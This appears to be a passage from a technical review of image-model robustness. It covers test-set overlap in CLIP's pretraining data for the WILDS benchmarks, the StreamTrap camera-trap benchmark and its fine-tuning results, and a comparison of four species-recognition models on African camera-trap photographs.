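All these retraining experiments used ImageNet variants or similar everyday images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues considered iWildCam and FMoW for the 2023 study but left them out, partly because CLIP's zero-shot scores on them were so low. If deleting similar images lowered ViT-B/32's iWildCam score by the same fraction as its ImageNet-Sketch score, it would fall only from 7.45% to about 6.6%, which could easily be noise. The researchers also found the shifts in ImageNet variants easier for people to recognise, since people can easily tell a sketch of a dog from a photograph of one.

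CLIP's accuracy must be at least the share of test images whose class it recalls correctly, so its low scores limit how much it can have memorised. Chi and colleagues' accuracies for ViT-B/16 put that share below 15% on iWildCam's OOD test set and below 17% on FMoW's. On Camelyon17, where guessing gets half the images right, a recalled share $m$ gives an accuracy of about $m+(1-m)/2$, so the measured 50.1% implies an $m$ of only 0.2%. OpenAI trained ViT-L/14 on the same data, but its higher scores give looser limits of 29% on iWildCam, 21% on FMoW and 28% on Camelyon17. The true shares are probably much smaller, since a model also gets images right by recognising what they show.

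This argument covers only memorised answers. CLIP's training set could contain many iWildCam photographs with captions that do not name the animal, much as it contains Country211 images without their countries. These would barely affect zero-shot scores, but they could improve the image features that fine-tuning builds on. However, good features do not require overlap, since the features DINO learned from ImageNet alone did better on average than CLIP's in Singh and colleagues' tests.

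How closely CLIP's training images resemble a test set can explain its weak results as well as its strong ones. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP gets only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST's. Miller and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that FMoW may be a similar case.

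An audit of WILDS for overlap with pretraining data would have to match cameras, hospitals and locations as well as individual images, because the datasets define a shift by the source of the images. A photograph that an iWildCam test camera took on another day is not a duplicate of any test image, but it shows the same background and probably the same species, so the camera is no longer new to a model trained on that photograph. The same problem arises with another patch from Camelyon17's test hospital, or a picture of an FMoW test location from the same years.

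An open web collection such as LAION would allow such an audit. The copy detector and threshold in *Aligning Forest and Trees* come from *DataComp*, whose evaluation suite includes all three test sets, so the same method could serve as a first step. Researchers could also adapt the pruning method from the 2023 study by using the WILDS training set in place of ImageNet. They would delete every web image closer to an OOD test image than any WILDS training image is, retrain CLIP, and fine-tune it on the WILDS training set. The fine-tuning matters because zero-shot scores are too low to show a drop.

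Overlap is a greater concern for specialised models. CLIP's weak zero-shot scores provide no evidence about these models, which trained on other data. BioCLIP 2's training set includes camera-trap images captioned with species names, so a copied test image would come with the correct answer, unlike most of the copies in Country211. The satellite models pretrained on FMoW used no labels, so any overlap with the WILDS test images could help only by making their features better adapted. A pathology model trained on slides from Camelyon17's test hospital could also have learned features that handle that hospital's staining, even without tumour labels.

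## Field tests at new camera sites and over time

iWildCam tests a model once, on photographs from cameras absent from its training data. Ecologists usually leave a camera in one place for months or years, and they want their model to stay accurate there as the vegetation, light and animals change. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues built a benchmark called StreamTrap to test this. They took archived photographs from 546 cameras in 17 LILA BC datasets and replayed them in the order in which the cameras took them.

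For each camera, the procedure is as follows:

1. MegaDetector finds the animals, and the code crops each one with a margin around it. Photographs without a confident detection, or with more than one species, drop out.
2. The code divides the crops into 30-day intervals and merges any interval with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one.
3. Within each interval, it splits the images into a training set and a test set, keeping all frames from one burst together. The test set has equal numbers of each species.
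4. A model trains on the labelled images from every interval so far, then classifies the test images of the next interval.

The score is the accuracy for each species, averaged over species and then over intervals. Only cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months qualified, which was about one in nine cameras.

### Short species lists make the task easier

On StreamTrap, zero-shot BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% and zero-shot CLIP averaged 72.3%. On iWildCam's OOD validation set, Singh and colleagues measured only 16.8% for zero-shot CLIP, also averaged over classes. Much of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. On StreamTrap, a model chooses only among the species that occur at each camera, usually 5 to 20, whereas iWildCam has 182 classes.

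Jeon and colleagues tested how the list of candidate names affects accuracy on ten randomly chosen cameras. When BioCLIP 2 had to choose among 1,096 names, its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. That list is longer than most projects would need. They describe it as all the classes in StreamTrap, but their class counts for the 17 datasets add up to only 342, so the list probably includes animals from outside the benchmark. With 182 names, BioCLIP 2 would presumably score between 37.8% and 82.5%.

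StreamTrap is easier than iWildCam in other ways. It has no empty frames, although about 42% of the images in the source datasets contain no animal. It also leaves out species with fewer than ten images in an interval. When Jeon and colleagues added these rare species to the test on the same ten cameras, BioCLIP 2's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 73.1%.

A short list of candidate species is realistic for most projects, but accuracy varies widely between sites. BioCLIP 2 exceeds 90% at 161 cameras but scores between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The model's average confidence on unlabelled photographs predicts its accuracy at a site only moderately well, so an ecologist would have to label some photographs to measure it. Scores from two sites are also hard to compare, because one camera may have 5 candidate species and another 20.

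### Fine-tuning as photographs accumulate

Jeon and colleagues compared several ways of using BioCLIP 2 on 20 cameras, which they chose to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores.

| Version of BioCLIP 2 | Average accuracy on 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning on all intervals so far | 53.2% |
| Adjusted fine-tuning on all intervals so far | 82.2% |
| Adjusted fine-tuning on images from the whole period | 90.4% |

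Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than no training at every one of the 20 cameras. One reason is that the two most common species supply about 71% of the images at a typical camera, which leaves few examples of the others. The mix of species also changes from one interval to the next. For each pair of successive intervals, Jeon and colleagues measure the change as

$$D_j=\sum_{c}\lvert q_{c,j+1}-q_{c,j}\rvert$$

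where $q_{c,j}$ is the share of images in interval $j$ that show species $c$. They then average $D_j$ over all the pairs at a camera. If a camera photographs 80% deer and 20% foxes in one month and equal numbers in the next, the change is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The maximum is 2, when two successive months have no species in common. Two cameras that the paper uses as examples have averages of 0.12 and 0.77.

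The scoring may make ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it would be in use. Fine-tuning on a camera's photographs teaches a model which species are common there, but that knowledge doesn't help on a test set with equal numbers of each species. Real collections can be very uneven. In a North Carolina project described in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026), 56% of the 2.2 million wildlife images showed white-tailed deer. Measuring plain accuracy on each camera's real mix of photographs would show whether ordinary fine-tuning is as harmful in practice as the table suggests.

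The adjusted version uses balanced softmax and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Balanced softmax is a modified cross-entropy loss that gives each species a bonus during training that grows with its number of images, much as repeated captions do in FLYP's loss. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a 1,024-by-1,024 weight matrix, the correction is the product of a 1,024-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,024 matrix, which together have 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

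Balanced softmax and LoRA work only in combination. When Jeon and colleagues trained on images from the whole period, full fine-tuning scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0% and both together 90.3%. The gain over zero-shot BioCLIP 2 is smaller across all 116 cameras with complete results, which include the 20 above. On these, the adjusted version averages about 83% as data accumulate, compared with 79% for the zero-shot model.

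Labelled photographs from a site can partly replace a species list. With 1,096 names to choose from, the adjusted version scored 76.7% on the ten randomly chosen cameras, about twice the zero-shot model's 37.8%. But training on a site can make a model worse at recognising rare animals. When the test included rare species, the version trained on the whole period fell from 88.3% to 66.8%, below the zero-shot model's 73.1%.

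### Deciding when to update

Updating a model on more labelled data does not always improve its accuracy in the next interval. Jeon and colleagues collected equal numbers of cases in which an update helped and cases in which it did not. The updated model scored 89.6% against the old model's 64.6% in the first group, and 65.3% against 86.2% in the second. Rules for deciding when to update, based on the model's confidence or on image features, were right only 47–48% of the time, no better than chance.

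Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, as in WiSE-FT, raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.2% on 50 other cameras. Picking the best past or current version of the model for each interval raised it to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% from training on the whole period. These are upper limits, because Jeon and colleagues chose the settings and versions using labels from future intervals, which an ecologist would not have.

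StreamTrap can show a drop in accuracy without showing its cause, because light, vegetation and animals change together at a real site. At six cameras, even the adjusted version trained on the whole period scored more than ten points below the zero-shot model. Jeon and colleagues attribute these failures to differences between the training and test images, such as mostly daytime photographs in one set and mostly night-time ones in the other. A controlled experiment would change only the lighting to test its effect.

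### Four open models at new African sites

A project with a new camera and no labelled photographs has to choose among existing models. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared four of them on 31,131 archived photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi:

- DeepFaune-SSA uses MegaDetector to find the animal and a DINOv3 network to name it. Fergus fine-tuned the network on 52,292 images of 33 kinds of African animal.
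- SpeciesNet, from Google, also starts with MegaDetector. Its classifier trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. It takes the country into account and gives a broader label, such as the family, when it is uncertain.
- YOLOv10x and YOLO26x find and name animals in a single step. Fergus's group trained both on the same regional images as DeepFaune-SSA.

Fergus excluded two collections that had supplied training images, then searched the remaining test images for copies and found no identical files. A search for images with a similar overall appearance flagged 7,042 possible near-duplicates, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison and inspection by eye ruled them all out. The test projects had contributed no images to the regional training set, so their cameras were new as well. The check covered only the regional training images. It did not cover SpeciesNet's training data,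 where any overlap would favour SpeciesNet, or the much larger collections used to pretrain MegaDetector and DINOv3.

Photographs from one camera share a background and often the same animals, so they provide less information than the same number of independent photographs. Fergus therefore computed confidence intervals by drawing whole camera sites at random, with replacement, 1,000 times. The Namibian dataset does not identify its sites, so he drew whole image sequences instead, which may make the interval too narrow.

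| Model | Species accuracy (95% interval) | Macro F1 | Images in which the model found an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% (89.4–90.8) | 90.2 | 98.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0% (50.3–55.7) | 60.6 | 97.7% |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6% (53.9–57.4) | 61.7 | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | 54.7% (52.9–56.6) | 61.3 | 75.5% |

SpeciesNet's errors seem to cluster at particular sites. Its interval extends 2.7 points either side of its score, but would extend only about 0.6 points if all the photographs were independent. Its accuracy was only 34.2% in the Malawian woodland, while DeepFaune-SSA scored between 89.4% and 91.3% in all three countries.

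The species scores cover 27,678 of the photographs. The other 3,453 show close relatives of animals on DeepFaune-SSA's list, such as the Cape porcupine, and for these Fergus counted a prediction as correct if it named the right genus. Including them raises DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.3%.

### Why SpeciesNet scores so low

SpeciesNet rarely names the wrong species. It gave a species name for only 57% of the photographs, and 93.6% of those names were correct. For another 31.7%, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because they would not trigger an alert for buffalo. If a broader label is good enough, as it may be when sorting photographs for a survey, SpeciesNet is right about 85% of the time.

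Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports results from camera-trap projects held out of SpeciesNet's training, where the model named a species 83% of the time and was right in 94.5% of those cases. In the African test, its species names were almost equally accurate, but it gave them much less often. The two tests contain different animals, so the difference cannot be attributed to new sites alone.

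DeepFaune-SSA had an easier task than SpeciesNet in one respect. Every test photograph showed an animal from its list of 33 or a close relative, while SpeciesNet had to choose from a much longer list, even after filtering by country. Fergus both developed and tested DeepFaune-SSA, and no independent group has yet confirmed the 90.1% figure.

The YOLO models were trained on the same regional images as DeepFaune-SSA, so Fergus attributes their lower scores to the single-step design. But DeepFaune-SSA also benefits from the pretraining of MegaDetector and DINOv3, and the comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the design. The contributions of finding and naming animals are easier to estimate. When YOLOv10x found an animal, it named it correctly about 72% of the time. At that rate, finding animals as often as DeepFaune-SSA would raise its accuracy to about 71%, and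 the remaining 19 points of the gap would have to come from better naming.

Fergus's sample has at most 1,000 images of each species from each dataset and no empty frames, so it does not match the mix of photographs a camera takes and cannot show how often a model would report an animal that is not there. Such errors matter for the alert software that Fergus built around these models. One Kenyan project uses the software to open a water valve when a camera photographs an elephant. That project runs YOLO26x rather than DeepFaune-SSA. Fergus reports no accuracy measurements from the sites where the software is in use.
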